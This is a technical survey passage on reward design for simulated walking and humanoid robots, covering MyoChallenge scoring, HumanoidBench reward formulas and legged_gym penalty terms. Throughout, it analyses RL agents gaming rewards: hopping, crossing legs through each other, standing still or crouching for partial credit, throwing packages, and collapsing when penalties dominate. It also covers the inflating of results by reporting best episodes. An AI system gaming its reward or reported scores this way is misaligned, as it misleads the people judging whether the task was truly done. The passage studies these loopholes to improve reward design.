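A model that hops at the requested velocity does what the contest asked. But the organisers also wanted natural locomotion, and by that standard hopping is a reward exploit. NNAISENSE explained these gaits by saying that the reward itself was unnatural, because nobody rewards people for keeping a constant speed.

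The third-placed team, Jolly Roger, noticed that its agents tended to cross their legs because the simulator let one leg pass through the other, which real legs can't do. This is best described as a model exploit, assuming the legs had no contact shapes. If they had contact shapes and the engine missed the collision, it would be a physics exploit. The team added a penalty for crossed legs, which it detected from the positions of the head and feet relative to the pelvis. Another team saw the same scissoring gait and found that it made the model extremely brittle when the requested direction changed sharply.

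The changing requests helped because they exposed gaits that worked only in a straight line. Firework's crab-walkers could hold a constant speed but often fell when the request changed. The team solved this by first training a model to run as fast as it could, an objective close to the one used in 2017. The model ran at over 4 metres per second with a gait that looked human. The team then lowered the target speed in five stages to 1.25 metres per second, retraining each time, and the resulting model walked naturally and rarely fell. Going straight from fast running to slow walking worked less well, and the team couldn't fully explain why starting with fast running led to a better gait.

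Most of the improvement in gait came from entrants, who wrote their own training rewards and kept the official formula for the final score. Ljungström added penalties for straight knees, for legs that pointed sideways and for a pelvis that faced away from the direction of travel. He used only penalties because, when he tried positive rewards, his agents optimized those instead of the real objective. He suspected that the penalties had also limited exploration and ruled out some better solutions.

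Lance Rane, who came seventh, trained his model partly on recordings of human walking and reports that its movement was lifelike. He scored 9,853 after about 100 hours of processor time, compared with NNAISENSE's 130,000. A model could evidently score well with a natural gait, but it earned no extra points for one.

### Turning, stopping and bionic limbs, 2019 to 2024

The 2019 contest, Learn to Move, required more varied movement. In *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021) describe a task in which a three-dimensional model had to follow target velocities, change direction, and switch between walking and standing. Because the target velocity was zero for only part of the run, an agent couldn't do well by keeping one steady gait or by never moving. The best entries turned quickly and stopped from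 a walk. According to Song and colleagues, nobody had previously shown such movements in simulations of this kind without using recorded human motion.

Besides comparisons with human recordings, they suggest pushing a model unexpectedly to see whether it recovers as a person would. They also explain that a score rewarding only low effort would mark some ordinary human behaviour as a failure. People move economically in tasks they have practised, like walking, but someone who puts on a powered leg brace for the first time walks inefficiently and improves over days or weeks.

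The developers of MyoSuite started their own annual contest, MyoChallenge, in 2022. Its locomotion tasks were a game of chase tag in 2023 and crossing uneven ground with a prosthetic leg in 2024. *MyoChallenge 2024* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents the 2024 contest as a benchmark for controlling biological and mechanical limbs together.

### Success first, effort second

By 2025 the organisers were ranking teams by success rate and no longer by a sum of rewards. *MyoChallenge 2025* describes two tasks, returning a table tennis ball and scoring a penalty kick in soccer. Only the soccer task involves walking, and its model has 290 muscles in the legs and trunk and no arms. In the second phase, the organisers used muscle effort to order teams whose success rates were within 10 per cent of each other.

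Under this rule, low effort can't make up for failing the task. In the first phase of the soccer task, Servette MyoClub scored in 100 per cent of trials with an effort of 0.9265, while Ligament Legends never scored and had an effort of 0.2393. If the organisers had subtracted effort from the success rate with a weight above about 1.5, Ligament Legends would have beaten Servette MyoClub.

The table tennis rules also define success narrowly. The paddle must hit the ball exactly once, and the ball must go directly to the opponent's side. The trial ends if the paddle touches the ball twice or the ball bounces twice on the agent's side, so an agent can't juggle the ball until it has a good shot.

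The tie-break can make a consistent ranking impossible, because two teams can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose three teams succeed in 64, 56 and 48 per cent of trials, and the less successful a team is, the less effort it uses. The second team beats the first on effort and the third beats the second on effort, but the first beats the third on success. Measuring every team's distance from the leader would avoid this. The tie-break also lets an entrant move up the table by giving up several points of success to save a tiny amount of effort.

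The final table tennis results don't quite follow the rule either.

| Published rank | Team | Success | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ActingAI | 64% | 0.1306 |
| 2 | BioSyn | 60% | 0.1297 |
| 3 | LNSGroup | 61% | 0.8473 |

The three teams' success rates are within 10 per cent of each other, so effort should decide the order. The published order is ActingAI, BioSyn, LNSGroup. Effort explains why BioSyn placed ahead of LNSGroup, which succeeded slightly more often but used 6.5 times the effort. But BioSyn should then have won, because its effort is 0.0009 lower than ActingAI's. Ranking by success alone wouldn't produce the published order either, because LNSGroup would be second.

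The most likely explanation is that the organisers recalculated the efforts for publication. A note with the results defines the new measure as mean squared activation with a weight of 1. The gap between the top two teams is under 1 per cent, so a slightly different measure during the contest could easily have put ActingAI ahead. However, *MyoChallenge 2025* doesn't list the original values. Servette MyoClub's published effort in the second phase of the soccer task is also 1.3174, even though mean squared activation can't exceed 1, so either the soccer figures use a different scale or the printed formula leaves something out.

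Treating the three teams as tied was reasonable in itself. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a rate near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a gap of 4 points could well be due to chance.

It's less clear that the tie-break led anyone to train for low effort. ActingAI's published training reward covers gripping the paddle, moving it to the right place and returning the ball, with no term for effort. Its policy chose target joint angles, which a separate controller converted into muscle signals, and the team credits this design with reducing energy use. LNSGroup's policy controlled the muscles directly. ActingAI's low effort may have been mostly a side effect of its control design.

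### The motor-driven pelvis

Both muscles and motors drive the table tennis model. It has 273 muscles in its trunk and right arm but no working legs, so the organisers gave the pelvis two position-controlled motors that slide it forwards, backwards and sideways to imitate the steps a player takes along the table.

Moving the pelvis with motors is a sensible way to simplify the task, but it gives the model an ability that no person has. The pelvis can move without pushing on the ground or risking a fall, and apparently without adding to the measured effort, which counts muscle activation. An agent that slides its whole body towards the ball instead of reaching for it can use its muscles less and do better in the tie-break. LNSGroup controlled the pelvis with a fixed rule that steadied the trunk, so that learning could focus on the arm. The contest's rules allowed this, since every team had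 the same motors. However, the effort figures understate the effort a complete body would need and aren't comparable with human measurements.

### The harder second phase

In the first phase of the table tennis task, the ball always left at the same velocity and its starting position varied by only 5 to 10 centimetres in each direction, so one well-rehearsed stroke could be enough. In the second phase, the ball came at various speeds from across a metre of the table's width, and the organisers varied the paddle's mass and the ball's friction. The final evaluation used a wider range of paddle masses (90 to 200 grams) than the practice version (100 to 150 grams).

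The CIAO Group's success rate fell from 96 per cent in the first phase to 1 per cent in the second, while ActingAI's fell from 100 to 64. The 11 teams that beat the organisers' baseline in the first phase averaged 76 per cent there, and the nine teams that had any success in the second phase averaged 31. Some of the drop occurred because the second phase was harder, and the organisers don't guarantee that every ball in it was returnable. But ActingAI's controller returned most of them, so CIAO's result suggests that its controller had learned little beyond the original serve. Reda and colleagues' walker failed similarly when it started from unfamiliar poses.

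The soccer task became harder between phases. In the first phase, the goalkeeper stood still and the model had 20 seconds to score from a fixed starting position. In the final evaluation, the model had 10 seconds, its starting position and joint angles varied, and the goalkeeper moved in 90 per cent of trials, tracking the ball in half of those. Servette MyoClub, the only team to score in either phase, dropped from 100 per cent to 32 per cent.

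Its model approached the ball slowly and kicked it gently. The organisers see this as an example of how optimising a competition's objective differs from moving like an athlete. A goal counts however gently the ball rolls in, so the rule did not directly reward running up and striking the ball hard.

The scoring rule only partly explains the small kick. The team trained its policy with a reward equal to the ball's forward speed, provided the ball travelled within 45 degrees of the goal's direction, so a harder kick would have earned more. The policy started from KINESIS, which could already walk, while policies trained on the whole task from scratch never scored. Further training after the policy had learned to kick cut its energy use but left its success rate at about 34 per cent in the team's own tests. The small kick therefore looks more like the limit of what the policy had learned than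 an exploit. The team also thinks the policy may have performed worse because its observations lacked information about the goalkeeper.

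## Reward terms in HumanoidBench's locomotion tasks

HumanoidBench applies the Control Suite's style of reward to a much more realistic body, the motor-driven Unitree H1. Sferrazza and colleagues wrote 27 tasks, which researchers can run with or without the modified Shadow Hands. Fifteen involve handling objects, such as unloading a truck or shooting a basketball. The other 12 are locomotion tasks: walking, standing, running, reaching for a point, clearing hurdles, crawling through a tunnel, navigating a maze, sitting down, balancing on an unstable board, climbing stairs, crossing slopes and weaving between poles. Sitting and balancing each have a simple and a hard version, so there are 14 locomotion environments. An episode lasts at most 1000 steps, or 20 simulated seconds.

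Each task also has a target return, which is 700 for walking and six of the other locomotion tasks. Sferrazza and colleagues describe these targets as a qualitative sign of success. Other researchers have since used them to normalise scores, so it matters what a robot must do to reach them.

### The walking reward, term by term

The reward for walking is a product of four terms:

r = h · u · e · s

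- h is the head-height term, which is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 metres up and has a margin of 0.41 metres
- u is the term for an upright torso, with the same very wide margin as in the Control Suite
- e is the effort term, (4 + q)/5, where q is 1 when the motors have no input and falls towards 0 as the input grows
- s is the speed term, which is 1 when the forward speed is at least 1 metre per second and has a margin of 1 metre per second

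An episode ends early if the pelvis drops below 0.2 metres, by which point the robot is practically on the floor. This rule does little to define walking, because the head-height term is much stricter. With the tolerance function's default bell shape, a robot that shuffled on its knees with its head at 1 metre would keep only about 0.3 per cent of the reward.

As in the Control Suite, the effort term e ranges only from 0.8 to 1, and its influence is probably even smaller in practice. Sferrazza and colleagues compute q from the "actuation inputs", with a margin of 10. If these inputs are the agent's commands, which lie between −1 and 1, even a full command is well inside the margin, and e never drops below about 0.995. The commands are also target joint angles by default, so the term would penalise certain poses instead of effort. If the inputs are torques in newton-metres, the term works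 better for small torques but hardly distinguishes a hip motor producing 50 N m from one producing 150 N m, because both are far outside the margin.

Adding the hands weakens the term further, because the average then covers 61 motors, 42 of which move the hands. An agent that keeps the hands relaxed and drives all 19 body motors as hard as it can loses at most about 6 per cent of its reward.

### Running, circling and walking sideways

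The stated goal of the walking task is to keep the forward speed close to 1 metre per second, but a robot earns full marks for speed at 1 metre per second or anything faster, even 5 metres per second. Going faster earns no extra reward, so an agent has no particular reason to run, but a high score doesn't show that it can hold a requested speed. A target that penalises speeds both above and below it, like the one in the 2018 prosthetics contest, would test that.

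It is also unclear which direction counts as forward. Sferrazza and colleagues give two definitions of walking speed, each with a different loophole. Their task summary defines it along a fixed axis of the simulated world, while the appendix that lists the reward formulas defines it along the robot's own forward axis.

If speed is measured along the robot's own axis, a robot that walks in circles at 1 metre per second earns the full 1000 points without getting anywhere. In the stair and slope tasks, which use the same speed term, it could circle on a flat stretch. Measuring speed along a fixed axis reduces the reward for circling to about 320 to 430 points, depending on the shape of the speed term, because the robot spends half its time moving the wrong way. But the robot can then earn the full 1000 points by walking sideways or backwards, as long as it moves in the right direction.

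The two definitions can't both be right, and only the benchmark's code can show which one applies. Under either definition, researchers could guard against circling by reporting the distance between the robot's starting and final positions.

### What a motionless robot earns

A robot that stands still in the walking task keeps its height, posture and effort terms, so its return depends on the speed term's value at zero speed. That value is 0 if the term falls linearly to zero, 0.1 with the tolerance function's default settings, and one sixth if the task includes the floor used in the Control Suite's humanoid code. Standing still therefore earns between 0 and 167 points, well short of the 700-point target. The same range applies to running.

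Some of the other tasks add terms together, and there a motionless robot does much better. In the pole task, the robot has to move forward through a dense forest of thin poles without touching them. Its reward is

r = c · (0.5 · h · u · e + 0.5 · s)

where c is 0.1 while the robot is touching a pole and 1 otherwise. Half of the reward is for standing stably. A robot that never enters the forest can't hit a pole, and it earns between 500 and 583 points, or 71 to 83 per cent of the target. To reach 700, it only has to creep forward at 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second.

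The other half of the reward is for speed, regardless of posture. A robot sliding along the floor at 1 metre per second could earn 500 points if the termination rule did not end the episode when the pelvis falls below 0.6 metres. The rule still allows walking in a deep crouch.

The crawling task adds up four terms, weighted 0.1 for low effort, 0.25 for height, 0.25 for pelvis orientation and 0.4 for speed. It multiplies the sum by a term that depends only on whether the robot is within 1 metre of the tunnel's centre line, not on how far along the tunnel it is or whether it has entered. A robot that gets into the right pose and stays there earns up to 600 points from the first three terms, and up to 67 more if the speed term isn't zero at rest.

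Reaching is the most generous task. The robot has to touch a random point with its left hand, and the reward for each step is

r = 5p + 5 (if the hand is within 1 metre) + 10 (if it is within 5 centimetres) − 0.0001‖v‖²

where p is 1 when the pelvis is upright and v is the robot's velocity. Standing upright earns 5,000 points over an episode, and standing upright with the hand somewhere within a metre of the point earns 10,000. The target is 12,000. A robot that stands close to the point throughout has to touch it for only 200 of the 1000 steps, or 4 seconds, to make up the difference. The penalty for motion is too small to matter, since it would cancel one of the 5-point terms only if ‖v‖ reached about 224.

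The reward for the sitting task multiplies terms for posture, effort and stillness by the average of two others, one for the robot's height and one for its position relative to the chair. A robot that squats at seat height away from the chair can therefore earn half the reward. The formula has no term for contact with the seat.

| Task | Behaviour | Return | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or run | Stands still | 0–167 | 700 |
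| Pole | Stands still | 500–583 | 700 |
| Crawl | Holds the crawling pose | 600–667 | 700 |
| Reach | Stands with the hand within 1 m of the point | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Sit | Squats at seat height, away from the chair | 500 | 750 |

These figures use an effort term of 1 and don't account for the time needed to get into position. With the lowest possible effort term, the motionless robot in the pole task would score 400 to 483 points.

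The returns of a random policy also show the difference between adding and multiplying reward terms. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists these returns. For the H1 without hands, the random policy earns 2.4 points in the walking task and 273 in the crawling task, which is 39 per cent of the crawling target. The crawling return is high partly because the task has no fall rule, so a collapsed robot keeps earning points for being low and near the centre line. In the pole task, which adds its terms but ends the episode after a fall, the random policy earns only 20 points.

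### The original results

Sferrazza and colleagues trained four algorithms on the version with hands. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and trains on imagined experience, while TD-MPC2 uses a learned model to plan its actions. SAC and PPO learn without a model. The team ran all but PPO for about 48 hours per task, with three random seeds. In that time DreamerV3 and SAC collected 10 million steps, but TD-MPC2 only 2 million. The table shows average returns, with DreamerV3's best episodes (averaged over the seeds) in the last column.

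| Task | Target | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SAC | DreamerV3, best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 700 | 800 | 782 | 32 | 932 |
| Stand | 800 | 623 | 809 | 208 | 933 |
| Run | 700 | 634 | 93 | 5 | 896 |
| Reach | 12,000 | 7,581 | 7,316 | 4,565 | 9,832 |
| Hurdle | 700 | 126 | 46 | 13 | 397 |
| Crawl | 700 | 879 | 957 | 330 | 985 |
| Maze | 1,200 | 272 | 244 | 145 | 593 |
| Sit, simple | 750 | 891 | 411 | 148 | 936 |
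| Sit, hard | 750 | 433 | 343 | 55 | 915 |
| Balance, simple | 800 | 20 | 41 | 62 | 95 |
| Balance, hard | 800 | 46 | 48 | 43 | 114 |
| Stair | 700 | 131 | 70 | 14 | 411 |
| Slope | 700 | 437 | 119 | 6 | 928 |
| Pole | 700 | 658 | 226 | 46 | 952 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each passed the target in three of the 14 environments, and SAC passed none. These results are from 2024, and later algorithms do much better.

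In the crawling task, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both averaged well above the 667 points a robot could earn by just holding the pose, so their robots must have been moving. DreamerV3's best episodes in the pole task scored 952, which also required forward motion. Its average of 658 is harder to interpret because the standard deviation is 343. The robot may have walked through the poles in some runs and done much worse in others.

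The reaching scores look more suspicious. No algorithm's best episodes averaged more than 10,000, the score a robot earns by standing near the target without touching it. DreamerV3's averaged 9,832 and TD-MPC2's averaged 9,728. These scores are what one would expect if the robots learned to stand nearby and rarely made contact, but they don't prove it, because a robot could also get such a score by spending some time far from the target and some time touching it. Counting the steps in which the hand touched the target would settle the question.

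TD-MPC2 averaged 93 in the running task, no more than a robot might earn by standing still. The robot may have stood still, run briefly and fallen, or done something in between.

Reporting only the best returns can create an evaluation exploit, because a paper could describe a task as solved even when the average return is far below the target. In the standing task, SAC averaged 208 points, but its best episodes reached 810, just above the target. The gap is larger in push, a manipulation task in which the robot earns a bonus of 1,000 for moving a box to a chosen place. DreamerV3's best episodes earned 1,000 points, but its average was −1,252. Sferrazza and colleagues publish both the average and best returns for these tasks.

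### Hands, PPO and the training budget

HumanoidBench also tested why the hands make walking so much harder to learn. The algorithms learned significantly faster when the robot kept its hands and all their sensor readings but the 42 hand commands were fixed at zero. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from having too many commands to explore, and less from the extra weight or information.

HumanoidBench tested PPO on only four tasks, and it did so badly at walking that its curve isn't visible on the plot. PPO trained on just four simulated robots at a time. HumanoidBench later used PPO to train a separate reaching policy on 32,768 robots at once for 2 billion steps, and that policy was good enough to use as a building block for other tasks. So the poor walking result reflects the training budget at least as much as the algorithm.

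To reduce the computation needed for the large training run, HumanoidBench removed the hands and, like ManiSkill, switched off all contacts except those between the feet and the ground. The trained policies still worked in the full simulation with all contacts on, which is good evidence that they hadn't learned to rely on passing one leg through the other.

### Robots that brace against hurdles

The hurdle task has the clearest documented failure of the locomotion tasks. Its reward is the same as for running, with a target speed of 5 metres per second, except that it drops to a tenth while the robot is touching a hurdle. Sferrazza and colleagues report that the robot learned to run at the right speed but not to jump. Instead, it adopted poses that let it hit the hurdle and stay stable afterwards.

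The robot earns very little by bracing. If it leans motionless on a hurdle, it gets at most about 17 points over a whole episode, a tenth of what it would get for standing still in the running task. Nearly all of its return comes from the run-up. DreamerV3's average of 126 points is what two and a half seconds of running at full speed would earn. Because this score is so far below the target, bracing is better described as a local optimum than as the reward exploit it resembles. The robot does well until it reaches the hurdle, where a clumsy attempt to jump earns no more than a collision.

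Sferrazza and colleagues say the robot braces to avoid ending the episode. But their list of rules for the task includes no way for an episode to end before 1000 steps. If the list is complete, the robot wouldn't lose the rest of the episode by falling, so it would have even less reason to brace.

HumanoidBench describes the hurdle task as a hard exploration problem and notes that in earlier work with Gym's Walker2d, a reward for moving forward was enough for the body to learn to jump over obstacles. The H1 is much harder to control, so such a reward may not be enough. Designers could add a bonus for each hurdle cleared. The maze task already has bonuses of this kind (100 points for the first checkpoint, 200 for the second and so on), but the algorithms still scored far below its target.

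Some later studies leave the hurdles out. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on nine of the locomotion environments and excluded the hurdles on the grounds that agents make no meaningful progress there within 10 million steps. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, because a task that every algorithm fails can't rank the algorithms. But it also removes the task in which the speed reward most visibly produces the wrong behaviour. The selection also happens to omit reaching, crawling and the poles, the three tasks in which a robot can come closest to the target without moving.

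### Rewards based on images and video

Luo and colleagues wanted to improve how the robots move by adding a second reward. Earlier researchers had used a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text, to measure how well a camera image of the robot matches a phrase such as "running". An agent can also exploit this reward. Running means alternating between different poses, but the reward is highest for whichever single pose looks most like running, so the agent learns to keep returning to that pose.

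MVR instead compares short videos with the task description, using four camera angles to reduce the effect of one leg hiding another. It learns from these comparisons which states of the robot are typical of good clips. The extra reward shrinks as the robot's behaviour comes to resemble the best clips it has produced so far, so the benchmark's own reward dominates. Luo and colleagues report that MVR outperformed two earlier methods that used vision-language models. MVR can discourage a bad posture that the benchmark's reward ignores, but it can't easily correct loopholes in that reward, because the extra reward has shrunk by the end.

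### Scores in 2026

Algorithms have become much more efficient since the original tests. Lyu and colleagues trained their algorithm, DR.Q, for 1 million simulated steps per task, a tenth as many as DreamerV3 had in the original tests, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Across 14 tasks with hands, DR.Q's average score was 58.9 per cent higher than that of FoG, another recent algorithm. DR.Q generally did worse, especially in some of the tasks with hands, without the part of its training that makes its internal description of the robot more informative about what will happen next. This fits the original finding that irrelevant information and motors are a large part of the difficulty.

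The average covers different tasks from the original locomotion set. Lyu and colleagues describe all 14 as locomotion tasks, but the benchmark classes basketball, opening a door and two versions of filling a bookshelf as manipulation. The average leaves out the hurdles, the maze and both balancing environments, which the team includes in its other set of 14 tasks, for the robot without hands.

The team uses success-normalised scores in both sets, so a random policy gets 0 and the target return gets 1. On this scale, the motionless robot without hands earns 0.71 to 0.83 in the pole task, 0.77 to 0.92 in the crawling task and about 0.83 in the reaching task. If it scored 0 in the other 11 tasks, its average over all 14 would be 0.16 to 0.18. That is too little to explain a high average, but it could account for a noticeable part of a low one. It is also easier for one algorithm to show a large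 relative gain over another when both averages are low.

### Thrown packages

The most striking examples of unintended behaviour come from the manipulation tasks. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could write better rewards than people. Their system, RDA, writes reward code, trains a policy with it, and uses videos of the result to revise the code. They compared RDA with the benchmark's rewards and with Eureka, an earlier system that revises its code using only numerical results. The four tasks were pushing a box, opening a door, moving a package and shooting a basketball.

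| Reward written by | Success rate | Match with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanoidBench's designers | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | slightly above RDA's | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |

In the package task, policies trained with Eureka's rewards threw the package to its destination. This is a legitimate solution by the benchmark's own standard, because the stated goal is only to move the package to the target position. Lee and colleagues treat it as a failure because they had instructed the robot to stand behind the package, stay in contact with it and push it. Those instructions were their own addition, and pushing is hardly compatible with the benchmark's reward, which includes up to 1 point per step for raising the package off the ground.

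Lee and colleagues give two accounts of how the robot behaved under the benchmark's original reward. In one, it succeeds by kicking or throwing the package. In the other, it reaches the package but doesn't complete the delivery. The low success rate across the four tasks fits the second account better.

RDA's rewards also produced an unintended strategy at first. The robot leaned its torso against the package and shoved it without using its hands properly. It succeeded every time, but the match with the instructions was only 0.30. After analyzing the videos, the system multiplied two reward terms so that moving the package earned nothing unless both hands were touching it. The same method keeps a kneeling robot from scoring well at walking. After further revisions, the match rose to 0.68.

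Since all the policies used the same learning algorithm, the comparison suggests that poor rewards, and not just weak algorithms, cause some of the low scores on HumanoidBench. However, RDA's final policy may have had much more training, because RDA tried eight rewards in each of five rounds and could continue training from the best earlier policy. Another vision-language model rated how well each video matched the instructions, and its ratings may be unreliable for fine details such as hand contact.

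## Penalty terms in GPU-parallel legged training

HumanoidBench's effort term reduces the reward by at most a fifth, so a simulated robot can thrash its limbs and still score well. On a real robot, the same thrashing can overheat motors and wear out gearboxes. Researchers who train walking policies for hardware therefore rely much more on penalty terms, such as those for high torque or jerky commands. They also train with thousands of simulated robots on one GPU.

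### Thousands of robots at once

In older set-ups, the CPU computed the physics while the GPU trained the neural network, and copying data between them took much of the time. NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym runs both on the GPU. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used it to train the four-legged robot ANYmal, and the code was released as legged_gym. In each training cycle, 4,096 simulated robots took 24 steps of 0.02 seconds in parallel, and the algorithm updated the policy from all 98,304 steps. The 1,500 cycles covered about 34 days of simulated experience and took under 20 minutes.

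The speed of GPU-parallel training makes exploits easier for the agent to find, because it tries far more movements, but it also makes them quicker to fix by revising the reward.

Rudin and colleagues trained with PPO, an algorithm that collects fresh experience for every update and then discards it. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for robot learning, describes PPO as a standard in the field for its robustness and simplicity. The designers of most of the rewards below judged them by the gaits that PPO produced.

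On the real ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues sent the policy's target joint angles straight to the motors, with no smoothing filter and no check for dangerous commands, so any smoothness had to come from training. The simulated robots always learned to trot, but they often dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low. The team tuned the weights of the reward terms to get a policy fit for the hardware.

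### The legged_gym reward

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. In the table, v is the velocity of the robot's body, ω is its rate of turning, q is the joint angles, and τ is the joint torques. An asterisk marks a commanded value, one dot marks a rate of change, and two dots mark an acceleration. The function φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/0.25) is 1 when the error x is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

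| Term | Formula | Weight | Unwanted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | φ(v*xy − vxy) | 1 | Wrong speed or direction |
| Angular velocity tracking | φ(ω*z − ωz) | 0.5 | Wrong rate of turning |
| Vertical velocity | −vz² | 4 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch velocity | −‖ωxy‖² | 0.05 | Rocking or wobbling of the body |
| Joint motion | −‖q̈‖² − ‖q̇‖² | 0.001 | Flailing or trembling legs |
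| Joint torques | −‖τ‖² | 0.00002 | Straining, for example in a deep crouch |
| Action rate | −‖q̇*‖² | 0.25 | Commands that jump back and forth |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Walking on the knees, kicking stair edges |
| Foot air time | Σ(t_air − 0.5), summed over the feet | 2 | Shuffling with tiny steps |

Rudin and colleagues say only that the penalties create smoother, more natural motion and that longer steps look better, so most of the last column is inferred from the formulas. Contact between the robot's body and the ground ends the episode, so it doesn't count as a collision.

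They also multiply every weight by the length of a time step, so a tracking term with weight 1 adds at most 1 point per second, however often the policy acts. Perfect tracking gives 1.5 points per second, or 30 over a full 20-second episode. The tracking terms are bounded and, as in the 2018 prosthetics contest, going too fast reduces the reward as much as going too slow by the same amount.

A robot can earn much of the reward by standing still when the commanded speed is low. A motionless robot commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second earns 0.02 points per second for linear velocity and the full 0.5 for not turning, about a third of the maximum. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, it earns 58 per cent.

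Some of the printed weights can't be read literally. A robot that kept all four shanks on the ground for a whole episode would lose only 0.08 points out of 30 through the collision term. As printed, this penalty is too small to matter, like the ligament penalty in the 2017 running contest. The action-rate penalty is far too large as printed. If the targets for all 12 joints move by 0.1 radians per step, they move at 5 radians per second, and the penalty is 75 points per second, fifty times the best possible tracking reward. The term makes sense only if the code uses the plain difference between one step's targets and the next, which reduces the penalty to 0.03 points per second. The same applies to the joint-acceleration term. Someone who rebuilt the reward from the table alone could easily end up with a robot that doesn't move its legs.

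The air-time term has a different weakness. If it gives its reward when a foot lands, a 5-second swing earns 0.18 points, while eight ordinary 0.6-second swings earn 0.03 in total, so the term by itself rewards holding one leg in the air more than walking normally. *MuJoCo Playground* has a revised version that gives no reward for a short step, more for a longer one, and nothing extra beyond a maximum time.

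The weights also depend on the robot. Rudin and colleagues reused them unchanged for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. For Unitree's A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalty. This is a little surprising, since the squared penalty would have shrunk anyway with the lower torque a lighter robot needs. The two-legged robot Cassie learned to walk only with an extra reward for standing on one foot.

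### When falling early pays

Penalties that are too heavy can make falling early the best policy, as with the effort penalty on muscles. A simplified reward with only the linear tracking term and a group of penalties shows when this happens. The commanded speed is 1 metre per second, and an episode lasts 20 seconds unless a fall ends it. The penalty rates below are invented, and the returns are undiscounted.

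| Behaviour | Tracking per second | Penalties per second | Return | Return with penalties × 6 | Return with clipping, original penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks well | 0.95 | 0.25 | 14.0 | −11.0 | 14.0 |
| Walks clumsily | 0.50 | 1.00 | −10.0 | −110.0 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.6 | −5.6 | 0 |
| Collapses after 0.5 s | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

With the original penalties, walking well clearly scores highest, but an agent that has so far learned only to walk clumsily can gain almost 10 points by collapsing. With penalties six times as heavy, collapsing scores highest of the four behaviours. Collapsing is less of a risk under the full legged_gym reward, because the points for not turning make standing still a safer alternative.

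One remedy is to penalize the agent for falling. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces the reward code for Unitree's H1 humanoid in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. The code gives falling a weight of −200 and tracking the commanded speed a weight of 1. The fall penalty applies to only a single step, however. If the software multiplies it by a step length of 0.02 seconds, it comes to 4 points, equal to the reward for four seconds of perfect speed tracking. In the example with heavy penalties, a fall penalty of 4 would lower the score for collapsing to −5.2, still slightly better than standing still and much better than walking. A fixed fall penalty works only if it exceeds the other penalties that the agent avoids by falling.

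### Clipping the total at zero

The more common fix is to add up all the reward terms for a step and replace a negative total with zero. *MuJoCo Playground* does this in its locomotion tasks. LeggedGym-Ex, a derivative of legged_gym, documents it in *legged robot config* as an option that is on by default. No step can then have a negative reward, so an agent never gains by ending the episode.

In the last column of the table, walking clumsily, standing still and collapsing all earn 0, so the reward no longer distinguishes a robot that is almost walking from one lying on the floor. In practice the total varies from step to step, so a clumsy walker will have some positive steps to learn from. But wherever the total is below zero, larger penalties have no effect, so a robot whose total is already −0.5 can thrash ten times harder without lowering its reward.

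Clipping the total reward at zero also weakens the penalty for short, violent events. Suppose a stride takes ten steps. Nine of them earn 0.8 each, and on the tenth the robot slams its foot down so hard that the penalties bring that step's total to −8. Without clipping, the average is −0.08 per step, and the agent has a strong reason to land more softly. With clipping, the average is 0.72, because the robot loses only the 0.8 it would otherwise have earned on the tenth step. That loss is too small for a policy meant to run on hardware, where a single hard impact can break a gearbox. The Control Suite's cap on rewards, by contrast, limits what an agent can gain from one violent step.

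It also matters whether a penalty is added before or after the reward is clipped. *MuJoCo Playground* lists a termination penalty among the terms it sums before clipping, so a robot that falls can lose at most its reward for that step and the rewards it would have received by continuing.

A gentler approach is to begin with light penalties and increase them once the robot can stay up. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) raises all its penalty weights as episodes get longer. This resembles the adaptive effort weight that Schumacher and colleagues used for muscle-driven walking, but the trigger is weaker because episode length measures only survival. A robot that had learned only to stand would also reach full-length episodes, so the penalties would rise before it took its first step. Seo and colleagues also give a small bonus for every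 timestep without a fall, which adds to the incentive to stand. Their robots did still learn to walk.

### Rewards as lists of parts

Isaac Lab turned the reward into a list of separate weighted functions, which users can add, remove or reweight without changing the rest of the task. Its H1 configuration, for example, switches off the penalty on vertical velocity. *MuJoCo Playground* writes each task as one block of code but draws on a longer list of 16 terms. Several of these cover how high to lift the feet, when in the gait cycle to lift them, and how little to slide them along the ground, so they partly prescribe the gait as well as discouraging bad motion. The list also includes a penalty for standing still whose printed formula depends only on the commanded speed. The robot can't change the command, so that formula couldn't influence its behaviour, and the working code must contain something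 more.

*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao et al., 2026) combines Isaac Lab's structure with a GPU version of MuJoCo. Its velocity task penalises rapid body rotation, angular momentum, joint-limit violations, abrupt changes of command and sliding feet. Two other features help directly against exploits. The framework logs the sum of every reward term over each episode, so a designer can see whether a policy's return comes from following commands or merely from avoiding penalties. It also detects infinite or undefined values and saves the preceding states for replay, which helps trace the failure to its source. This check would still miss a physics exploit that produces ordinary-looking values.

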